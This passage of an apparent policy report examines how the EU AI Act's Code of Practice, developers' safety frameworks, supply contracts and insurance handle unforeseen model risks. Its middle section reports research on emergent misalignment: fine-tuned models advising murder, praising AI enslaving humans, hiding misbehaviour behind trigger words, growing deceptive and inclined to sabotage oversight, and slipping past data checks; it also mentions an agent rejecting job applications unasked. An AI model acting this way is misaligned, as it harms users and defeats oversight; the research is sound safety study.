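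If the provider accepts that the risk is systemic, it must work out how the harm might occur, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must set measurable levels of danger in advance for the four standard risks, but it can use different criteria for any other risk if such levels are unsuitable. The provider therefore has more freedom over the risks it has had the least time to think about.

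The discovery may also force the provider to revise its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. Examples include:

- new abilities from further training, extra tools or more computation per answer
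- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

Here the model has not changed, so the last ground fits best. The provider would have to repeat the full risk assessment as well as rewrite the report. A near miss at a competitor can have the same effect, which makes it harder for a provider to claim it had no warning of a risk already seen in a similar model.

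The Code sets a firm time limit for only some report updates. A provider that deliberately changes a model must update its report before releasing the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. When someone discovers an ability in a model that hasn't changed, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

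Serious incidents are more urgent, and Measure 9.3 gives developers the same deadlines for a first report to the AI Office as the Act sets for high-risk systems: two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model or a cyberattack like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

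A reasonable suspicion that the model played a part in an incident is enough to require a report. The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If the assistant broke data-protection law by naming the tenant, the 15-day limit might apply. But the 15 days start only when the model provider learns that its model was involved, which the agency is unlikely to report. The provider has to tell customers and users how to report incidents and check sources such as news stories and incident databases. These steps don't help much if the only people who know about the episode are a letting agent and a tenant who cannot work out how the agent identified her.

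None of these deadlines apply when an outside researcher finds the ability before anyone is hurt, so a warning that arrives in time to prevent harm has the looser deadline. This is partly sensible, because a provider needs time to check whether a reported ability is real, but a final deadline of, say, 60 days would allow time for that.

### What the developers' own frameworks provide

Signatories must describe in a Safety and Security Framework how they allocate responsibility, and send the framework to the AI Office without redactions. Most large developers had already published a document of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with several of them, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

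Few of these documents named a risk owner at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers and found that only Microsoft explicitly did so, by giving designated senior executives authority over risks. Microsoft scored 75% on this criterion, Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, and no other company more than 25%. Companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. A release procedure is useful when a known risk reaches the people in charge, but it does not make anyone responsible for noticing a new risk six months later.

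Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be the natural person to take on an unlisted risk. But its framework did not specify whether this officer owns all AI-related risks or only advises the people who do. Those roles belong to different lines of defence under Measure 8.1. If the officer is only an adviser, it is unclear from the framework which executive would have to act.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on risks and the company's leadership can override it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Leadership therefore decides what to do about a new risk once it reaches them, but that doesn't establish who has the job of managing it. The Institute wants OpenAI to remove this override power. That would make the group more independent, but it would also turn advisers into decision-makers, and the Code deliberately puts ownership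 with the executives who run the business. OpenAI has since explained how its practices line up with the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, July 2026).

The same index credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to its framework as new kinds of risk. This is a reasonable way to handle a risk that becomes clear over several years. But when users suddenly discover a new ability in a model, somebody has to act before the next edition of the framework, and the December 2025 grading did not find an explicit risk owner at Google DeepMind either. xAI showed some thought about risk ownership but gave few details.

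The grades measure only what companies had published by late 2025. A company may have assigned an owner internally or named one in the version it gave the AI Office, and outsiders cannot easily check. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found limited visibility into how providers escalate and respond to new findings before and after release, even for biological risks, which are on every signatory's list.

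### A risk that belongs to no business line

Measure 8.1 works well for a risk that comes from an identifiable part of the business. If a new coding product makes cyberattacks easier, the executive who runs that product owns the risk and can change the product. The risk from a model's ability to identify anonymous writers is harder to assign, and it can be left without an owner even when every executive describes the facts correctly. The head of research can argue that the ability is harmless until someone gives the model a file of old letters, the head of the company's own chatbot can point out that the chatbot has no such file, and the head of API sales can add that customers decide what to connect.

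The Code's text offers a good reply to this. Under Measure 8.1, ownership covers the processes for assessing and reducing systemic risks as well as the risks themselves, and the Code's glossary defines assessment to include identifying them. The executives who own these processes are therefore responsible for finding new risks and making sure that somebody deals with each one. On this reading, the three executives cannot all decline a new risk, because deciding who should own it is already part of their job.

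The reply is convincing when a single executive owns the whole process. But the Code allows a company to divide ownership among several "suitable members" of its management, and it has no rule for a risk that none of them covers. Three owners could each search their own area properly and still miss a risk that lies outside all three. The chief risk officer might spot the gap, since that role includes conducting risk assessments, but would still need one of the owners to accept responsibility for the risk. The board committee could decide who owns it, if it heard about the problem. *Effet utile* favours the broader reading, under which an allocation that leaves a systemic risk with nobody has failed, even if every process has an owner.

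Even a perfect allocation of responsibility would apply only within the company, because the Code commits only the model provider that signs it. It cannot give tasks to a cloud host, a fine-tuner or a letting agency. Its recitals encourage cooperation with companies further down the chain, including agreements to share information about risks. A provider can also restrict uses in its licence or offer safety tools to its customers. It has to monitor its model in products it runs itself, but the Code contains no matching duty for products that other companies run. A provider whose model is on a service like Amazon's Bedrock cannot see the prompts there.

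In the tenant's case, the model provider's head of research might accept responsibility for the risk on the first day and start training a version that refuses to name anonymous writers. The old version stays in use until the cloud host installs the new one and the fine-tuner retrains on it. The quickest remedy is to disconnect the assistant from the old letters, and only the product company, which never signed the Code, can do that.

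## An experiment in which narrow fine-tuning had broad effects

A model provider that follows the Code tests the model it releases. A customer can then fine-tune that model on a few thousand examples and end up with one that behaves very differently, in ways neither company planned. Researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, and their collaborators produced the best-known demonstration of this. They posted their first results in February 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026.

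Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. The requests were ordinary, such as one for a function that copies a file. Every answer consisted only of code with a security hole, and the data contained no mention that the code was unsafe. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

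The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times. A second copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), so the figure depends heavily on the questions asked.

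The researchers also trained three kinds of control model:

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
| --- | --- |
| Insecure code in answer to ordinary requests | 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model became readier to help with harmful requests |

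The code alone cannot explain the result, because fine-tuning on the same code did little damage when the user in the training examples had asked for it. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent matters. An assistant looks malicious when it gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user, but not when the user wants an example for a class. They called the broad effect of the fine-tuning "emergent misalignment".

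The effect was stronger in more capable models. The same data made about half of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned but had almost no effect on the small GPT-4o mini. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models, some from 2026, on 32 datasets and checked each for 16 kinds of bad behaviour. Among the five strongest models, about 22% of the tested combinations of dataset and behaviour showed a clear increase in bad behaviour, even though some datasets were harmless. These five were still weaker than the leading models of 2026, about which there is much less evidence.

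### An accidental discovery

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "a totally accidental finding". His group had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. When asked to rate itself, the model trained on insecure code scored the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a researcher in the group, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. The disturbing answers appeared only when the group moved on to harmless questions.

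The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, the referees disagreed about how surprising it was. One called it very surprising, while another argued that earlier work had already traced a model's refusals to a single direction in its internal activity, so one would expect narrow training to weaken refusals on every subject. Betley and colleagues replied that their model had a different problem, because it still refused many dangerous requests but answered innocent ones maliciously.

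That reply is convincing on the specific behaviour. But the sceptical referee also pointed out that fine-tuning on unsafe data was already known to make models less safe, so the general risk that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety was foreseeable before 2025. Nobody had foreseen the narrower risk that a model trained to write bad code would recommend murder, but it was still foreseeable, because any large developer could have run the experiment, which needed only 6,000 examples and eight questions.

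### Where the behaviour comes from

The leading explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, and fine-tuning brings it out. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns, called features, and looked for those that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The most important one was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

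Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The proposed explanation is that playing a bad character makes bad code more likely, so training on bad code strengthens the character, which then appears in other conversations.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. When they strengthened a single feature, up to 62% of an ordinary model's answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

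The fine-tuning data still matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples led to a misalignment rate of 20%, while a different 5% led to as much as 60%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the prompts' layout, not their content, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

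### Whether checks would catch it

A company could inspect the training data before fine-tuning. In the original experiment, however, OpenAI's automatic checks did not recognise the datasets as malicious, according to the researchers' reply in the *Peer Review File*.

Newer models are not much better at spotting the danger unaided. Chen and colleagues gave leading models a sample of a dataset and a description of the model it would train, and asked whether a particular bad behaviour would increase. The right answer was "yes" half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing at random.

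Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster for the job. One AI system reads the data and reports any harmful patterns, another scores how strongly and how broadly those patterns push a model towards bad behaviour, and a simple statistical formula turns the scores into a probability. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. It also helped find suspicious examples that OpenAI's filter had let through in a collection of ordinary chat conversations. Removing them made models safer on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. (OpenAI helped fund the study, and one of its authors works there.) The forecaster can help a company choose which datasets to examine more closely, but it isn't reliable enough to approve or reject them by itself.

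The alternative is to test the finished model. In the original experiment, asking the eight questions would have been enough to reveal the problem, but a firm that sells a coding assistant would normally test its coding. A standard safety test might also have missed it, since the model refused the napalm request.

Some forms of this misalignment are harder to detect. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be "evil", and the misalignment was strongest when the questions were formatted like the training data. Models that seemed unaffected by fine-tuning on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked for replies formatted as code.

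A single misalignment score can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports on eight open models, some of which had nearly the same overall misalignment rate but quite different kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

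Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. Broad misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But this method requires knowing which feature to watch, and a customer who fine-tunes through an API cannot see inside the model.

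The misalignment is easier to repair than to detect. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, brought it almost back to normal. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Fine-tuning through an API and on downloaded weights

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They sent their data to OpenAI, which trained the model on its own computers and kept it there. OpenAI could therefore screen the data, test the model before the researchers used it, watch how they used it and switch it off.

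They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba Cloud. Anyone can download its weights (its parameters) and train them further on their own or rented computers. This can all happen without Alibaba seeing the data or knowing that the new model exists, and Alibaba cannot recall the downloaded copies. It can publish a warning or a better version, but users can ignore both.

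A provider that offers fine-tuning through an API can also withdraw it, as OpenAI has since begun to do. In May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning from starting. Active customers can begin new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The customer guesses that OpenAI is closing the service to save money. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. Closing the training service therefore does nothing about a faulty model already in use, though OpenAI could still test it. Some customers will probably move to open models, which no provider can test once customers are running them.

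### Who caused the risk

The fine-tuner is the obvious candidate to own the risk, because it chose the data and the problem didn't arise with secure code. Chen and colleagues also found that the dataset explained more of the variation in their results than the model did. A firm that sells a fine-tuned model is well placed to know where its training examples came from and whether they are correct.

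*Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, with no malicious content in the training data. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers were misaligned, about the same share as an earlier study found after training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues concede that the effect is unlikely when a company curates its data carefully, but these results suggest that checking for errors and malice isn't always enough.

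The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it did the original training. If the malicious character comes from stories in that training data, the fine-tuner only activated it. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Qwen that had not yet had any training as an assistant, so safety training cannot be its only source. The provider's choices also affect the size of the problem. A customer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o on the same 6,000 examples would have seen the rate of misaligned answers rise from 20% to about 50%. Chen and colleagues' finding about datasets does not clear the provider, because the original training data for all their models probably included many stories about villains.

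The provider can say in its defence that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before somebody else retrained it. Models from several companies react the same way, and nobody has yet shown how to build a capable model that doesn't. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites tests of several changes to the fine-tuning process, none of which fully confined the bad behaviour to its original subject. It would be harsh to blame a provider for failing to use a method that does not exist, but the provider could still warn its customers and give them a test for the problem.

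The host ran the training, and without its computers there would have been no misaligned model. A host that runs a fine-tuning service has the data and the finished model before anyone else uses it, while one that only rents out machines may know nothing about either. Even a fine-tuning service has a good reason not to read all its customers' data, which may include medical records or trade secrets, and the filters available in 2025 would have missed the insecure code anyway. Privacy is a much weaker objection to testing the finished model, because a host can ask it eight questions without reading the customer's data.

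OpenAI both provided and hosted GPT-4o, so it is the best choice to own the risk of unexpected side effects from fine-tuning. It could test every fine-tuned model in the same way and stop serving a dangerous one. The customer should still be responsible for the quality of its data. When the weights are downloaded, the fine-tuner has to take responsibility for both the side effects and the data, since it may be the only party that knows the new model exists.

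The experiment harmed no one, so nobody owed compensation. One referee speculated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, might have shown the same effect when it called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. If a product did give harmful advice, the loss would fall first on the person who followed it.

### What publication changed

Before February 2025, all three parties could honestly have said they did not expect fine-tuning a model on bad code to make it give murderous advice. OpenAI could no longer say so by June 2025 at the latest, when its own researchers published their study. By then, it knew more about the effect than almost any of its customers and had a way to look for it inside the model.

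Fine-tuners lost the excuse that the risk was unforeseeable more gradually than providers did. Betley and colleagues put their questions, data and code online, so a specialist AI company had little reason not to run the test. A small firm that fine-tuned a model on landlords' letters might never have heard of it. If a quarter of those letters subtly misled tenants about their rights, the firm might see only typical business correspondence, while a provider that had read the research would recognise the danger. If the provider does not warn the firm and nobody tests the model, the risk has been foreseen but nobody has been made responsible for it.

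The publication showed that fine-tuning on one subject can change behaviour on others, so a company should now test outside the subject of its data. But it did not make every later surprise foreseeable. If a future model passes a reasonable set of such tests and then fails in an entirely new way, the company that ran them has a much better excuse than one that tested only the code its model wrote.

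### How little computation it took

The fine-tuning in the experiment, like the invented firm's training on letters, falls far below the EU's one-third threshold. One can estimate the compute used for the open Qwen model from mostly published figures, again counting six operations per parameter per token.

The Qwen model has about 32 billion parameters. Its training on code and related text used 5.5 trillion tokens, according to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024). That training started from the general Qwen2.5 model, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). The fine-tuning used 6,000 examples once each. Assuming an average of 500 tokens per example, that is 3 million tokens in all.

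| Training | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 3 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Original training, code stage only | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Original training, both stages | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |

The fine-tuning used about one part in 7.8 million of the original computation. The threshold of one third is 2.6 million times higher, or about 600,000 times higher if only the code stage counts as the original computation. The ratio depends only on the number of tokens, because the number of parameters cancels out. The estimate leaves out the model's later training as an assistant, and including it would make the ratio smaller. If the examples were ten times longer than assumed, the fine-tuning would still be about 260,000 times too small. Reaching the threshold would have taken almost 16 billion examples of 500 tokens each.

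Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The control model was trained on the same number of examples, all secure code, with roughly the same computation, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Any threshold low enough to cover the harmful fine-tuning would also cover the harmless fine-tuning and the work of almost every small firm that fine-tunes a model. A computation threshold can identify companies that have done enough training to count as developers in their own right, but somebody has to test how a model behaves to find out whether a small change has made it dangerous, or to decide whether the fine-tuner should be liable for it.

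## Contracts and insurance: what happens to a risk they do not name

Companies in the supply chain have usually divided losses among themselves by contract long before a court decides who is liable for what a model did. Small customers mostly click to accept a seller's standard terms. Those terms largely determine who bears the loss from a behaviour nobody imagined, even though no clause could have named it.

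### The terms of two model providers and a cloud host

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same version on 21 October 2026. OpenAI issued its Services Agreement in May 2025, and an update took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The table uses the May 2025 text, but the exceptions to the liability cap that ConductAtlas quotes from the current version are the same.

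The cloud host AWS (2026) last updated its Customer Agreement on 1 June 2026. Its rules on AI are in separate Service Terms, dated 11 May 2026, which AWS has since revised.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | None on how the model performs | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None |
| Claims the seller covers | Infringement of intellectual property by the service or its outputs | The same | Infringement by AWS services, and by the outputs of Amazon's own listed AI services |
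| Claims the customer covers | Claims about its data, or about uses that break Anthropic's rules | Claims about its data or its own product, or about uses that break the agreement | Any outside claim about its use of the service |
| Cap on most other liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, for the service at fault |
| Changes and withdrawal | May end the contract with 30 days' notice | May update the service; must notify customers if this materially reduces what it does | 12 months' notice before ending a major function, with exceptions; 30 days to end the whole agreement |

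The promises in the second and third rows are indemnities, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses from stated kinds of claim. The cap does not apply to the sellers' indemnities, but they cover only intellectual property claims. The seller may have to pay the whole bill if a model reproduces several pages of somebody's novel, but the indemnity does not cover losses that result when a model advises a user to hire a hitman, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o did.

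Fine-tuning weakens even this protection. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from a customer's modifications. AWS's exclusion for fine-tuning applies only if the infringement would not have happened without it.

OpenAI's position on fine-tuned models is less clear. Its *Business Terms* expressly excluded claims arising from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 agreement that replaced them mentions only "modification" by others, and it is unclear whether that includes training that OpenAI carries out on a customer's data. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withhold cover for outputs if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, which suggests that OpenAI covers some outputs of fine-tuned models.

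AWS's cover for outputs applies only to a list of Amazon's own services, which AWS extended in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Other companies' models on Bedrock come under separate terms, so a company that uses Claude there depends on those terms for any protection.

AWS also promises not to access a model that a customer has fine-tuned on Bedrock, except as needed to run the service or obey the law. The original provider cannot access the model at all. These limits protect customers' trade secrets, but they make it less likely that anyone except the customer will ask the finished model the eight questions that revealed the misaligned GPT-4o.

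Use restrictions move further risks to the customer. Anthropic's customers must judge for themselves whether an output suits their purpose, and must warn their users to check facts. Anthropic says its Usage Policy sets additional requirements for high-risk uses. AWS states in its terms that its AI services are not intended for critical systems whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, and makes the customer responsible for any liability from such uses.

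Under OpenAI's November 2026 terms, customers are responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions the agents take on the customers' behalf. In an earlier example, an agent rejected job applications while clearing a backlog of email. Under these terms, the customer would probably be responsible for the rejections, although it could argue that an agent doing something nobody requested is not acting on the customer's behalf.

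The sellers keep wide powers to suspend or change the service. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes there is a risk to the service, or if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive for legal or other reasons, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI may suspend access to prevent a security emergency. A customer can leave if an update materially reduces the service, but must decide within five business days of the notice.

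AWS's promise of 12 months' notice is the strongest of the three, though it has exceptions for emergencies, legal claims and compliance with the law. AWS can also end an agreement immediately if its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses ends. None of these clauses requires a seller to warn customers when it discovers that a model does something dangerous.

### A two-million-dollar loss

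Suppose a product company pays a model provider $60,000 a year and sells a bookkeeping assistant to small businesses. (All figures are invented.) The model turns out to tend to change unusual invoices to match earlier ones. The businesses overpay their suppliers by $1.5 million and cannot recover it. The product company spends $200,000 repairing the accounts and loses $300,000 in profits as customers leave. The total loss is $2 million, and none of the contracts mentions a model that alters invoices.

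The provider's indemnity doesn't apply, because nobody has infringed any intellectual property. The terms exclude lost profits, which removes $300,000 from the claim. To recover any of the other $1.7 million, the product company has to show that the provider broke a promise or was negligent. That is difficult when the provider sold the model "as is" and told customers to check its outputs. If the product company wins, the cap limits its award to $60,000, or 3% of the loss.

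The rest depends on the product company's contracts with its own customers. It may have accepted full liability, or copied its supplier and capped its liability at twelve months' fees. Suppose the affected businesses paid it $400,000 in total that year, and each lost more than it had paid.

| Who bears the loss | Product company has no cap | Product company has a cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | $60,000 | $60,000 |
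| Product company | $1,940,000 | $840,000 |
| Small businesses | $0 | $1,100,000 |

The table shows the best result the product company can expect from the provider. If the company fails to prove its case, it bears another $60,000 in either column. If it goes bankrupt, the small businesses will lose money even without a cap.

Under a cap based on past fees, a customer that has paid $5,000 a month for only two months can recover at most $10,000, although surprises may be most likely when a product is new. If the provider halves its prices and the customer's usage stays the same, the cap eventually halves too, but the possible damage does not change.

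The small businesses could try suing the model provider instead. Under OpenAI's agreement, the product company would have to cover OpenAI's costs from any claim related to the product company's application, without a cap. AWS asks for the same protection against claims about a customer's use of AWS services. Anthropic's version is narrower and might leave Anthropic to pay for harm from a permitted use. But it also covers claims related to the customer's inputs, and Anthropic could argue that the invoices were inputs.

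### What a contract cannot describe

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the observation that contracts are incomplete because it is too costly, and often impossible, to write down what should happen in every circumstance. When something happens that a contract does not cover, the outcome depends on who holds the "residual rights of control", meaning the right to make any decision about an asset that the contract does not specify. Grossman and Hart defined ownership as holding these rights. Hart and John Moore developed the theory further in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

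These rights also affect what companies do before anything goes wrong. Suppose only the provider can alter the bookkeeping model. A fix would be worth $200,000 to the product company and would cost the provider $50,000. A deal would gain the two companies $150,000 in total, or $75,000 each if they bargain as equals.

Now suppose the product company could have spent $60,000 in advance on detailed logs and tests that would have raised the value of the fix by $100,000, to $300,000. The two companies together would have gained from this investment. But the product company would have had to split the extra value with the provider, getting $50,000 for its $60,000, so it would not have made the investment. If it could have altered the model itself, it would have kept the whole $100,000 and made the investment.

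Control should therefore go to the party whose preparation matters most. But if all customers could alter the model themselves, the provider would have less reason to invest in making it easy to repair.

Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, the provider holds most of the residual rights over the model. It decides whether to retrain the model, update it or suspend a customer. The customer decides what to connect the model to, what instructions to give it and whether to stop using it. These rights would have been enough in the tenant's case, but they are less useful against a fault inside the model. A company that downloads an open model gets nearly all the control but loses the provider's help.

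Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a well-known difficulty for the theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that parties need not be able to describe future events if they can foresee what those events might cost or be worth to them, because they can then write a contract about the money alone.

The sellers' standard terms do this crudely. An "as is" clause and a liability cap apply to altered invoices, murderous advice and anything else the model might do, without describing any of it. The contracts largely settle who pays for an unexpected fault, but leave gaps about who has to fix it. The customer bears most of the loss even though the provider keeps most of the control over the model. A provider that considers only its contractual liability would have little reason to spend more than $60,000 repairing the bookkeeping model for this customer, although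 the risk of losing many customers at once may give it a much stronger reason.

### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Like the other high-risk rules, the requirement will not apply before December 2027. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what the requirement means in practice.

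Schnurr points out that a company often cannot sign an agreement with everyone whose work is in its product. A firm that builds a recruiting tool on another company's chat system may have no contract with the developer of the underlying model. An agent may call a web service for the first time mid-task, and the service's operator may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

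He recommends that each company make agreements only with its direct suppliers, which would then obtain what they need from their own suppliers. This is much more practical. However, a warning has to pass through every company in between, and the Act contains little on what those companies owe one another.

The Act allows but does not require the AI Office to draft voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026, Schnurr was still discussing what such terms could usefully contain. Without them, a small product company will probably have to accept whatever terms its model provider offers.

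It is also unclear whether Article 25(4) applies to suppliers that forbid high-risk use. Unlike Article 25(2), it has no exception for them. Schnurr argues that suppliers should still be able to opt out by clearly ruling out high-risk use in their terms, unless they market their product for such uses or have knowingly accepted them. This is his proposal for applying the Act, and a court might disagree.

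His test could be hard to apply to a company with many products. OpenAI's November 2026 terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In the same document, the terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare tell users to exercise independent professional judgement when making decisions about patients. A customer could argue that OpenAI knows clinicians use its models in their work, while OpenAI could reply that supporting a clinician is different from making a diagnosis.

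A written agreement can't list faults nobody has anticipated, so its most useful part for such risks would be a procedure, such as a requirement that the supplier report any serious fault within a week of finding it. Schnurr suggests that agreements name contacts and channels for urgent questions. If a supplier considers a weakness too sensitive to disclose, it could give the details to a trusted third party.

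He also thinks suppliers should be free to decline broad or speculative requests not linked to a specific duty. That would spare them a lot of paperwork, but any search for unknown risks is bound to be somewhat speculative. A company would do better to tie its questions to its duty to manage foreseeable risks than to ask a supplier for everything it knows.

Providers also need information from their customers. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that the original provider may remain responsible for compliance when a customer's fine-tuning is below the one-third threshold, even though the customer need not report it. Orrick therefore advises providers to demand reports and audit rights, restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed, and make the customer cover any fine that results from the customer's breach. However, a provider of an open model would lose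 the Act's open-source exemption if it imposed too many restrictions.

### Insurers and artificial intelligence

A company that cannot pass a loss to its supplier may hope to pass it to an insurer. Until recently, most business insurance policies neither explicitly covered AI nor excluded it. When a supplier's contract does not mention a behaviour, the customer usually bears the resulting loss. An insurer may have to cover that loss even if the policy does not mention it, because a broad policy covers whatever it does not exclude, and American courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

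Insurers have therefore started to add exclusions. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions.

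Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

An exclusion as broad as WR Berkley's applies whether or not anyone foresaw the AI's behaviour. A company that used AI carefully and suffered a freak accident would be in the same position as one that ignored repeated warnings. A claimant's allegation that AI played a part might be enough to start a dispute about cover.

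The insurers' main fear is that one model will cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 product companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the companies use the same model and the losses come from a shared fault, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with enough money to cover independent losses could go bankrupt when a shared fault causes them all in one year.

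Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from an AI provider's mistake. An undiscovered fault is especially worrying because the insurer cannot tell which of its customers share it.

Some insurers, by contrast, sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It can pay for damages and legal costs when an AI product performs worse than expected. According to the *Financial Times*, the insurer first assesses the model, and a mistake alone does not trigger a payout. The insurer might pay if, for example, the share of a chatbot's information that is correct fell from 95% to 85%.

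In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced insurance for its agents that depended on their passing a set of safety tests.

This kind of cover works best for faults that somebody can measure in advance. If Armilla's assessment had recorded how often the bookkeeping assistant copied invoices correctly, a fall in that figure might lead to a payment. But if the model had always altered unusual invoices and the assessment had missed it, its performance would not have fallen, and the product company would have to argue that the model had never met the agreed standard. The testing may be worth more than the policy, since an insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to look for them.

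### The case for caps and exclusions

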